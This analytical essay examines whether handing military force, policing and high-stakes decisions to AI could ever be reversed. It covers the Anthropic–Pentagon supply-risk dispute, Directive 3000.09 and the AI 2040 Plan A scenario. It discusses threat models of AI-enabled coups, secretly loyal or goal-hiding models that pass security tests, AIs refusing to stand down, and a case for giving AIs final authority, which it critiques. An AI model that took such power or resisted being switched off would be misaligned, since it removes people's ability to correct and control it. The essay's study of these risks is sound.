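The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) responds very differently to the fear of disempowerment, arguing that people should aim for a future in which AIs make most high-stakes decisions. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a June guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, identifies the danger as giving control to the wrong AIs, such as ones that only maximise profit.

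The essay's main reasons are that AIs could be more virtuous than people, more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with the rapid changes advanced technology brings. Bentham's Bulldog particularly emphasizes moral error. Nearly every past society did something now regarded as monstrous, such as keeping slaves or torturing prisoners, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. Future societies might include vast numbers of conscious digital minds, and humans could ignore their suffering much as most people now ignore that of wild animals.

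On this view, advice from AIs would not be enough, because people often ignore moral advice they dislike, and the most valuable corrections would tend to be the ones they resist most. Letting people veto a wiser AI would be like letting a beginner overrule the moves of chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming
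- real skill at philosophy and an interest in finding moral truth
- willingness to revise their values instead of locking them in
- preferences that stay stable unless there is a good reason to change them
- enough intelligence for the decisions in question
- a record of good decisions when less is at stake.

The last condition implies that AIs would first do something like running a company. Humans would then make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AIs, which would receive authority of their own only later. Political rights could give them that authority, since digital minds might eventually outnumber human voters by a huge margin.

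Bentham's Bulldog thinks a handoff would require people to "eventually give AIs control over the legal system", even if AIs already did much of the work in the economy and took part in cultural life. On this view, giving AIs that control is the decisive step, and people could stop before taking it to check whether the AIs meet the conditions.

The essay calls handing over power irreversible but argues that human rule can also lock in terrible institutions. If the handoff happens early, Bentham's Bulldog would like to make it reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention.

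This safeguard conflicts with the decisive step, because AIs that control the legal system would decide whether humans have met the requirements for a convention, whether its vote was valid and whether anyone must obey the result. If digital minds have most of the votes, humans could lose even a fair vote. The process would work only if the AIs allowed it to, which makes this a trust handoff in Kokotajlo's sense. Humans would also be most likely to use the process when AIs were making the unpopular moral corrections that are supposed to justify the handoff.

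A legal process for taking authority back from AIs would be stronger if it were independent of them. Human judges could keep control of a separate court with its own staff and records, and the AIs' authority could expire unless human voters renewed it. But somebody would still have to enforce the court's decisions.

### The case for self-government

Bentham's Bulldog compares handing power to AI with electing representatives. But voters can remove a representative at the next election, and she has to live under the laws she passes. She also needs other people to carry out her decisions, and they can refuse.

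The comparison with chess has a different weakness. A spectator can see that Carlsen plays better than a beginner because everyone agrees on what it means to win, but people don't agree on what makes a decision about taxes or wild animals a good one. The essay suggests asking philosophers whether AIs are better than the best humans at philosophy, but this would be a poor test of whether the AIs should rule people who reject the philosophers' values. It would also have the same problem as Carlsmith's conceptual research, where experts often keep disagreeing.

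A record of running a company well would not settle this either, because profit is weak evidence of how an AI would treat people who have nothing to sell. Robodebt, for example, could have looked successful to anyone who counted only the money it recovered.

Self-government also helps people find mistakes. People who received Robodebt notices knew something was wrong while the officials running the scheme were still defending it, and they could say so through newspapers, tribunals and a court. Even a very wise ruler would need that information, and people would have less reason to supply it if they could not make the ruler listen.

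Some people object to rule by AI even if it would govern well. A philosopher interviewed about Diella by Channels TV feared a machine "offering the 'right' answer, and preventing any deliberation". The philosopher said that a politician takes responsibility, whereas the idea here is that the machine is perfect and nobody can go against its decisions. On this view, a law belongs to citizens partly because they argue with each other about it and live with the result.

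These replies do not answer Bentham's Bulldog's best point, which is that animals, future people and possibly digital minds cannot vote, and an electorate can treat them terribly through a fully democratic procedure. But people could give AIs a weaker role than ruling, such as arguing these groups' case before parliament, with ministers obliged to publish an answer. This would correct fewer errors than AI rule if the AIs were right, but it would do much less harm if they were wrong.

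Keeping humans in charge does not guarantee that people can correct mistakes later. *Liberty by Design* assumes that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and warns that automating the executive and the military without stronger checks could give leaders so much power "that we may never be free again". Officials can now slow down or expose an unlawful order, though some did not during Robodebt. An obedient AI administration could remove that chance, even though every decision would still come from a human.

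### The dispute over Anthropic

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

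Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Amodei's denial does not rule out that some employees hold the reported views, but those views would not establish the company's policy. The leaders who criticised the idea work for companies that compete with Anthropic.

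Amodei's distinction is clear for driving, because a passenger can choose the destination and take a different car tomorrow. It is harder to apply inside a government. Sending out debt notices was also a task, but for several years Australia's Robodebt scheme did it in a way that, in practice, replaced the law parliament had passed.

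## Armed force and policing: why this handover may be final

Robodebt ended without anyone using force, because the government conceded in court and officials complied. If officials had defied a court order, a judge could have punished them for contempt, and police could have arrested them. Officials rarely defy court orders, partly because they know this can happen.

The same backing exists in much smaller cases. When a finance director phones the bank to cancel a payroll system's access, the bank normally just does it. If it refused, she could get a court order, and officers could enforce it. People who would never hand over force to AI build their argument on this:

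1. Taking back a function may require compulsion, because whoever holds it may refuse to give it up.
2. Soldiers and police carry out that compulsion, along with the people who control key systems such as electricity, communications and bank accounts.
3. If AIs fill those roles, humans can withdraw enforcement only if the AIs, or whoever commands them, consent.
4. Humans rely on the same compulsion as a last resort when they take back research, administration or anything else, so those functions become harder to take back too.

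Suppose a city hires one company to run its benefits office and its police drones, both with AI. The council finds that the benefits system is cutting off people who qualify, and votes to end the contract. It has the authority to do this, and it still employs clerks who could do the work. But the company refuses to hand over the records. The council would normally send the police to seize them, but the company's drones have replaced the police, so the council may have no way to enforce its decision.

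The word "may" in the first step matters because honest AIs that followed their instructions would return the drones when the council asked, and nobody would need to compel them. The council would be relying on the AIs' honesty, which Kokotajlo calls a trust handoff.

### Why rulers need other people

Handing armed force and policing to AI may be final even if the AIs always obey. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group, or even one person, could use obedient AIs to seize control of a state. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers. Anyone trying to take power illegally has to persuade many of these people to help, or at least not to interfere.

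In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but enough members got inside to vote against it within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Drones would not hold back in this way unless someone had designed them to.

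AI staff loyal to one leader could remove this check. Forethought imagines a country that hurries to replace soldiers with AI-controlled robots while tensions with a rival are rising. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. In some situations the robots will therefore carry out an illegal order, even if nobody was planning a coup when they arrived.

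AI soldiers and police could also be secretly loyal to someone else. If the head of an AI company had replaced its engineers with obedient AIs, he could tell those AIs to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, including models that the army later buys. Robots running on them might pass every security test and still turn on the government. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it.

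A few people might also have exclusive access to AI that is far better than human experts at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. This would help them directly, and also help them plant or detect hidden loyalties that others could not find.

An attempt to reverse the handover can fail even if developers solve alignment in the narrow sense of making AIs do what their commander intends. An AI army that obeyed a president could keep him in office after parliament had dismissed him. A general strike might not force him out, because he could replace the strikers with AIs too. He could eventually replace his own supporters, who would otherwise be best placed to remove him.

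The report, published in April 2025, describes abilities well beyond those of AIs at the time. AIs have quickly become better at hacking since then, as GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the UK AI Security Institute's network show. Replacing an army would also take many machines that can do a soldier's physical work, and people would see them arriving.

### AIs that can refuse an order

The safeguards in the report are meant to restore the check that human staff now provide. Governments would require military AIs to follow the law, and AIs that do research would refuse to plant secret loyalties. Independent teams would audit models for such loyalties, examining the training data and code as well as the finished model. An army would buy its AIs from several suppliers, and no single person could direct enough of them to stage a coup. Legislatures would hire people who understand the technology well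 enough to oversee these arrangements.

A rule that AIs must follow the law doesn't settle who decides what the law is. If a president's lawyers declare an emergency order valid and no court has ruled yet, a law-abiding robot still has to either follow the order or refuse it. South Korean soldiers faced the same problem and did not all respond the same way, but thousands of copies of one model probably would.

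An AI that can refuse a tyrant's order because it thinks the order is illegal could also refuse parliament's order to stand down for the same reason. One way to reduce this danger is to build AIs that may decline to use force but never resist being switched off. An officer can likewise take the rifle from a soldier who refuses to fire. A tyrant could exploit this rule by switching off the law-abiding AIs and installing others, but that would take time and give people a chance to notice.

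Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power. It puts more hope in those that no leader can remove alone, such as oversight by a legislature or terms of service that software enforces. All of them need to be in place before AIs can help with a coup, because afterwards the people who would benefit from weakening them may be in charge.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

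A dispute in 2026 tested one possible safeguard, a supplier's limits on how an army uses its AI. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms of use for the military allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

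That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Amodei wrote to the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

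Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage the government's systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

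The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He then made formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary in the department. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that someone at the company had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies that operation, based on media reports in the court record, as the one in January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designations,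 Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. Undisputed evidence showed that once the military has a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The two bans were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

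The D.C. Circuit appeals court disagreed about the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that the department had ample support for seeing a risk, because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had considered one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the commercial version and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also reasoned that an army has to replace old models with new ones, and that Anthropic shapes each new one.

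Differences between the two laws explain part of the disagreement. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" it, and the majority read this as requiring no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor who openly enforces limits on its product. Bot Mutiny recounts her warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the label.

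For now, the courts have set aside one designation and left the other in force, but neither case is over. Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. When Lin ruled, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

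### What the dispute says about control of force

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the banned purposes. If that is true, the two sides were fighting mainly over who decides. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that an army cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful operations, which is the government's best argument. A company's leaders also answer to no voters. *AI-Enabled Coups* lists the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to stage a coup, and a company that really could switch off an army's AI would hold a frightening amount of power.

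The state could threaten Anthropic with compulsory supply or exclusion from government work, while Anthropic could only decline to sign and go to court. A limit that exists only in a contract is therefore a weak check on a government that wants to ignore it, especially when the supplier cannot see how the government uses the product.

Buying from several suppliers stops any one company from controlling the army's AI, but it also lets a government replace any supplier that objects. For limits on force to hold, they would have to bind every supplier equally, so a legislature has to write them. Anthropic's point about surveillance law suggests that, until one does, "all lawful uses" is a much weaker limit than it sounds.

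The dispute also shows an army taking functions back from one company's AI. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon's instruction of 5 March allowed 180 days, until the start of September. On 25 September Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, wrote that the Pentagon was still removing it. The military had built Claude into classified systems and contractors' products, so some delay is unsurprising. But Claude was not resisting, the supplier had offered to help, and other companies were ready to supply replacements. Removing AI from an army could take much longer without those advantages.

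### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The department must test weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching off its functions.

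New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again from three before anyone uses them in the field. The directive exempts several kinds from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming missiles and other objects. A ship's crew facing dozens of missiles at once may not have time to approve each shot.

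The directive sets conditions for building autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them. It does not ban these weapons or, contrary to a common assumption, require a human to approve every attack. When the Pentagon revised the policy, its official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* adds that operators need not be in constant control and that "appropriate" has no agreed meaning. American diplomats said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation.

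The rules for semi-autonomous weapons, which don't need the senior review, leave another gap. These weapons may attack only targets that an operator has selected, but the operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the example of a swarm of drones that arrives twenty minutes later, when the tanks have scattered. The drones can either abandon the attack or search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the original group, in which case software is choosing the targets.

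The directive also doesn't cover cyber weapons or unarmed systems. It would not apply to an AI that disabled another country's power grid, or one that watched a whole population to identify possible rebels, although both strongly affect who can compel whom. The directive is the department's own policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

The handover of armed force to AI may be happening in the United States. In June, President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*), and the White House told the Pentagon in a memorandum to update the directive within 90 days. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an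 internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Much of the human control over today's weapons is a choice that a commander could reverse. Anduril, an American arms company, sells a drone called the Altius that can plausibly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A change in procedure could remove that operator. Restoring the operator would be just as simple at first, but harder if nobody had trained for the job in ten years.

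### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which governments have promised to keep a human in charge. America's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month Congress wrote into a defence law that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's order. Russia joined neither the British and French commitment nor the agreement between Biden and Xi.

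These are political commitments, and none of them gives other countries a way to verify compliance. A government could break its promise with a software update, which satellites could not detect.

The American wording from 2022 is stronger than the agreement with China because it covers the information a president receives as well as the decision. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If an AI replaced that officer, a president with its confident assessment and perhaps ten minutes to decide would be in the position of Kokotajlo's child king. The president would make the decision in name only, and no person would have checked the warning first.

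### The case for handing over security first

Some dangers may be too urgent to leave security until last. The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, published as a very rough draft, normally starts with research, but it also lists a military alternative for a developer that does not trust its AIs to do research. The developer would keep its AIs under control, use them to gain a military advantage, and use the extra time this gave it to make AI safe. For example, weapons that threatened a rival's data centres might stop the rival from racing ahead.

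Handing military production to AI is attractive because the work may be easier to check than research. Engineers can count missiles, fire a few at a target and measure how far they miss, but nobody can test a theory of how to align a superintelligence that way. Carlsmith would automate experimental research before conceptual research for much the same reason. The roadmap even suggests that a developer might let AIs too capable for its usual controls build robot armies, because that work might be unusually easy to verify.

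It also calls weapons research obviously dangerous and warns that AIs might hijack what they build. A firing test shows whether a robot can hit a target, but not whom it will obey during a coup, and the robots in Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's example pass their tests too. Ease of checking is therefore a good reason to let AIs manufacture weapons that humans operate, if someone independent inspects the software, but a poor reason to let AIs command those weapons.

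Under this plan, a state that gained a decisive advantage might also use it to attack or dominate its rivals instead of slowing down. A rival that saw the factories going up might strike before they were finished, and the developer would then lose the time it hoped to gain. According to the roadmap, these options are likely to work much better with more time and more government support, but a developer with that time and support would need them less.

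Plans to hand security to AI first are easier to justify when the AI's role is mainly defensive. Shooting down incoming missiles or blocking an intruder's connection requires speed, and people who want to remove an AI that does this work can usually do so without having to overcome its defences.

### Keeping force in human hands

Pope Leo XIV takes nearly the opposite view. On 30 October 2026 he told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He thinks many of the ethical principles are already known and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

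The argument for keeping people in charge of armed force is mainly about responsibility, so it would apply even to AIs that never made a mistake. If a drone kills the wrong family, somebody should have to answer for it. Concern about reversing the handover adds a practical reason, since a person who answers for the use of force can also refuse to use it.

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader demand when he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham is worried that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, so his proposal would restrict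 research as well as the use of force.

Both positions depend on what counts as oversight. Burnham's government is also planning Cyber Shield, whose agents may defend networks without human intervention. That is compatible with human control if control means the network's owner can always switch the agents off, but not if it means approving each action. Even when a human must approve every strike, an officer who approves a target every few seconds provides very little oversight.

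Human armies and police forces contain many separate people who can hesitate, leak information or refuse orders. This does not guarantee good government. Human soldiers have carried out every successful coup so far, and human police have enforced many unjust laws. But an army that kept one human at the top and replaced everyone else would lose most of the benefit of human forces, even though it would satisfy a rule requiring human control.

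### How much of the argument survives

Capable AIs might seize power that nobody gave them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI gets past the point of no return without having an army or a police force. An AI that is good at hacking could take over weapons meant for human command, and it could take over networked drones more easily than human soldiers. Refusing to put AIs in charge of enforcement is therefore not enough to keep other handovers reversible. People would also have to limit how many of their weapons an intruder could control remotely.

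A handover can also become final without force. Canada could not return to its old payroll system after adopting Phoenix because it had lost its pay advisers, and an AI model can cause hidden faults in its successor that remain after the first model is gone.

A state could also divide enforcement among several independent systems, so that if one refused to stand down, the others could compel it. This could work only if the systems really were independent. Copies of the same model under different brand names might all refuse for the same reason. Each part would also have to be small. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Human units with their own weapons and communications would be the most dependable independent part, because they are the least likely to share a software fault with the machines.

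Some military and policing powers would be easier to take back from an AI than others. A useful test is whether the AI, or the person who commands it, could use the power to stop the people who would take it back. This is more useful than asking whether a system enforces the law or can kill. A speed camera that issues fines enforces the law, but a worker can unbolt it if the council wants it gone. A ship's missile defences can kill without human approval, but they point at incoming missiles, and the crew can turn them off. A surveillance system that never hurts anybody, however, could identify the officials, judges and soldiers who were planning to withdraw it, and warn whoever wanted to keep it.

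The risk that a country cannot take enforcement back grows with the share of coercive power that AIs hold, rather than arriving at a single moment of handover. Once AIs, or a few people commanding them, could defeat everyone who might force them to stand down, humans can recover enforcement only with the consent of whoever controls that force. The same is true of any other function whose holder refuses to return it. They might consent, since well-aligned AIs under a lawful government would stand down when told to. But nobody could correct a mistake about whether the AIs were well aligned or whether the government would stay lawful. The threshold is also hard to see in advance, because it depends on how many people would refuse an order and how many machines would obey it, and a country may learn both only when someone gives the order.

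## AI 2040: Plan A: research for a decade, then the final say over force

The AI Futures Project would deliberately hand armed force to AI, as the last step in the most complete sequence yet written for handing functions to AI. Its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026 and goes year by year to 2040. More than a dozen supplements cover subjects such as inspecting data centres.

AI Futures Project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while other governments act as the authors think they would in reality, which includes trying to thwart America when it suits them. The story is therefore not evidence that events will go this way, but writing it tested whether the plan's steps fit together. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), a reply to a critic, says the authors often had to choose between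 ideas they liked because the ideas contradicted each other.

The clearest account of the last step is *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but is not listed as an author. It separates government's sovereignty layer (the final say over force) from its policy layer (ordinary decisions such as taxes and schools). Alexander presents the post as his own opinion, not the group's.

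### What happens before 2040

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American election, and in 2029 the new president offers China a joint set of rules. Neither side trusts the other, so each must be able to check everything. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides inspect. Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of the chips.

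Under the plan, AI companies also publish how they train their models and what their research computers are doing. Kokotajlo insisted on this because he doesn't trust ordinary auditors. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he worried that a company might behave during an auditor's monthly visit and then have weeks to do as it liked.

From the early 2030s, companies may train more capable models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. They stop in the mid-2030s, when the models are about as capable as the best human experts. These AIs transform the economy, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. The government pays everyone a dividend, which Alexander says rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

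Vast numbers of AIs work on alignment in guarded data centres. The network connections are so slow that smuggling a model out over them would take decades, and guards search visitors for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch for anything suspicious and report it to people. The plan relies on these barriers at first because nobody yet knows whether the AIs are trustworthy.

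In "AI 2040: Plan A", "research first" mainly means alignment research. AIs take over that work and much of the ordinary economy, but the participating countries restrict research that would make AIs more capable, and they want publicly released models to be bad at such research. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies should have automated other people's jobs first and "saved their own job for last", which is almost the opposite of what they are doing.

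Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they give the AIs the sovereignty layer, which is the final say over the use of force. America's president and China's leader still run daily affairs. But if someone stages a coup and tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses to launch them.

The date is flexible. In the story, AIs start building superintelligence soon after the handover, which Alexander attributes to narrative flow. He would give the AIs until 2100 if they thought they needed that long to be sure it was safe. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) reports that the authors would prefer a slower handoff than the one they wrote.

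### Why hand over force at all

Alexander answers that the remaining dangers would come from people. For example, treaties lapse. The START and New START agreements limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. By his count, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. An agreement on AI would have to survive every change of leader in both countries, including a change to one who thought cheating would win.

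Other dangers grow while the agreement holds. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips could use them to train a military AI, and "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that it would take somewhat more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement. Better chips and algorithms might eventually let people train dangerous AI on a university's computers, which no inspector could track. Alexander adds that a long delay has its own risks because AI might help prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics, a point the scenario's main text leaves out.

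Under the plan, researchers must therefore solve alignment before the agreement collapses or a secret project succeeds. Giving trustworthy AIs control of force would remove much of this time pressure, because the AIs could stop a government that cheated and refuse an unlawful launch.

Permanent control over force helps the AIs protect the agreement. If a new president could dismiss them on his first day in office, they would protect it little better than his predecessor's signature did. Any way for a good government to take back control of force would also let a bad one break its promise.

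### How AI could make an agreement last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) why AI might succeed where treaties fail. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) Human institutions drift because the people who run them die, change their minds and pass on their aims imperfectly. An AI's values are stored as digital data, so an institution can keep many copies and compare them to find and correct errors. If one AI drifts, other AIs can restore an earlier version of it. If something happens that the founders did not foresee, the institution can consult a stored copy of a mind that understood what they wanted.

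The three authors argue that an institution built like this could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. One condition is that no outsider is strong enough to overthrow it, and having the final say over force would largely meet that condition.

The same methods would also preserve a mistake. Suppose the founders of 2040 define a coup as any attempt to remove a head of state between elections. If a parliament lawfully impeached a corrupt president thirty years later, the AIs would protect him. Comparing copies would not reveal the mistake, because every copy would have the same definition. If one AI recognized the mistake, the others might treat this as drift and restore its earlier version.

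An agreement could set far fewer permanent rules than this. *Pause at least after unipolarity* describes a hypothetical Plan A coalition with something like a worldwide monopoly on violence, which would leave countries sovereign except on military matters and on building more powerful AIs. Fewer mistakes would then become permanent, but the coalition would still need a way to amend the rules it did set, and the AIs would need to accept amendments they thought unwise.

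### Data centres in Canada and Mongolia

The plan tries to keep everything reversible until 2040. Its main method is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, under which each side can destroy the computing power the other has built since the agreement began if the agreement fails. Without this, a renewed race would be much faster than the one the agreement stopped. A country that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away with the extra chips available in 2033.

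Kokotajlo describes two ways to arrange the destruction and would use both. Engineers could design each country's chips to stop working unless the rival keeps sending a code. Since someone might hack that system, each country would also build its new data centres where the rival's army could easily reach them. America would build in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each army would move on the rival's centres nearby, and the staff there would wreck their own chips to prevent their capture. Kokotajlo thinks this is less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia.

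He is open to countries other than those two. He points out that Mongolia has almost no AI industry and might welcome the bargaining power that comes with hosting the chips.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a related kind of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in 2025. Under it, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project by hacking it or, if necessary, attacking its data centres. This needs no treaty, but each state has to rely largely on spies to learn what the others are doing. Plan A's inspections and published research would give both sides much better warning, and each would have agreed in advance to leave its new data centres exposed to attack.

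Destroying chips would still be a poor way to take most functions back. Nobody can uninvent the algorithms that companies have published in the meantime, as Kokotajlo admits. After a few years in which only 8% of Americans had jobs, hospitals and factories would also have to replace their AIs with people who were badly out of practice. Canada had this problem with payroll, but here it would affect most of an economy. The countries would keep some older chips in storage, which might run essential services for a while.

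### "Dry tinder"

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, thinks the plan could make a later race far more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) compares the extra chips to flammable scaffolding that people build to study a fire outside their city.

His figures come from the AI Futures Project's own estimates. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year without the agreement would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some experiments take a week however many chips are available. That makes the one-day figure hard to believe, but even an explosion lasting a month or two might leave too little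 time to respond.

Deterrence then depends on whether a government would carry out its threat. Davidson argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests it might not. Fear of retaliation stops America from attacking Russia, and it could equally stop China from destroying American data centres after America had cheated. China would lose its own data centres in return and fall further behind, going from more than half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much, because the older chips in storage are mostly American. To prevent a quick recovery, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the physical economy. A leader would have to decide on all this quickly, since a delay of three days might be enough to lose.

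Davidson's possible fix is to let very reliable AIs bomb data centres without asking a human when they detect a violation. This would give AIs a large part of enforcement years before 2040, possibly before the alignment research meant to justify it is finished. It would also remove the person who could recognise a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

Kokotajlo concedes that governments might be too afraid to act. For example, an American company that has made real progress on alignment might start building superintelligence, and other countries might think it will probably be fine and not dare to wreck their economies. He considers this outcome better than the present course, because everyone would have had several years to study the risks. He also wants destruction to be so costly that nobody threatens it over a tariff dispute.

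Davidson would rather freeze the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative", but he worries that new algorithms are harder to withdraw than chips and more likely to break existing safety methods. Extra chips could also make it possible to use safer methods that need more computing power. Davidson's starting point is better for reversibility, because governments could build more chips later but would struggle to destroy valuable ones they had already built.

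### Who decides what is dangerous

The agreement has detailed rules for inspecting computers but hardly any for settling disputes. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AIs that keep learning on the job. Such AIs would be worth a lot of money but would undermine safety checks done before a model is used. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

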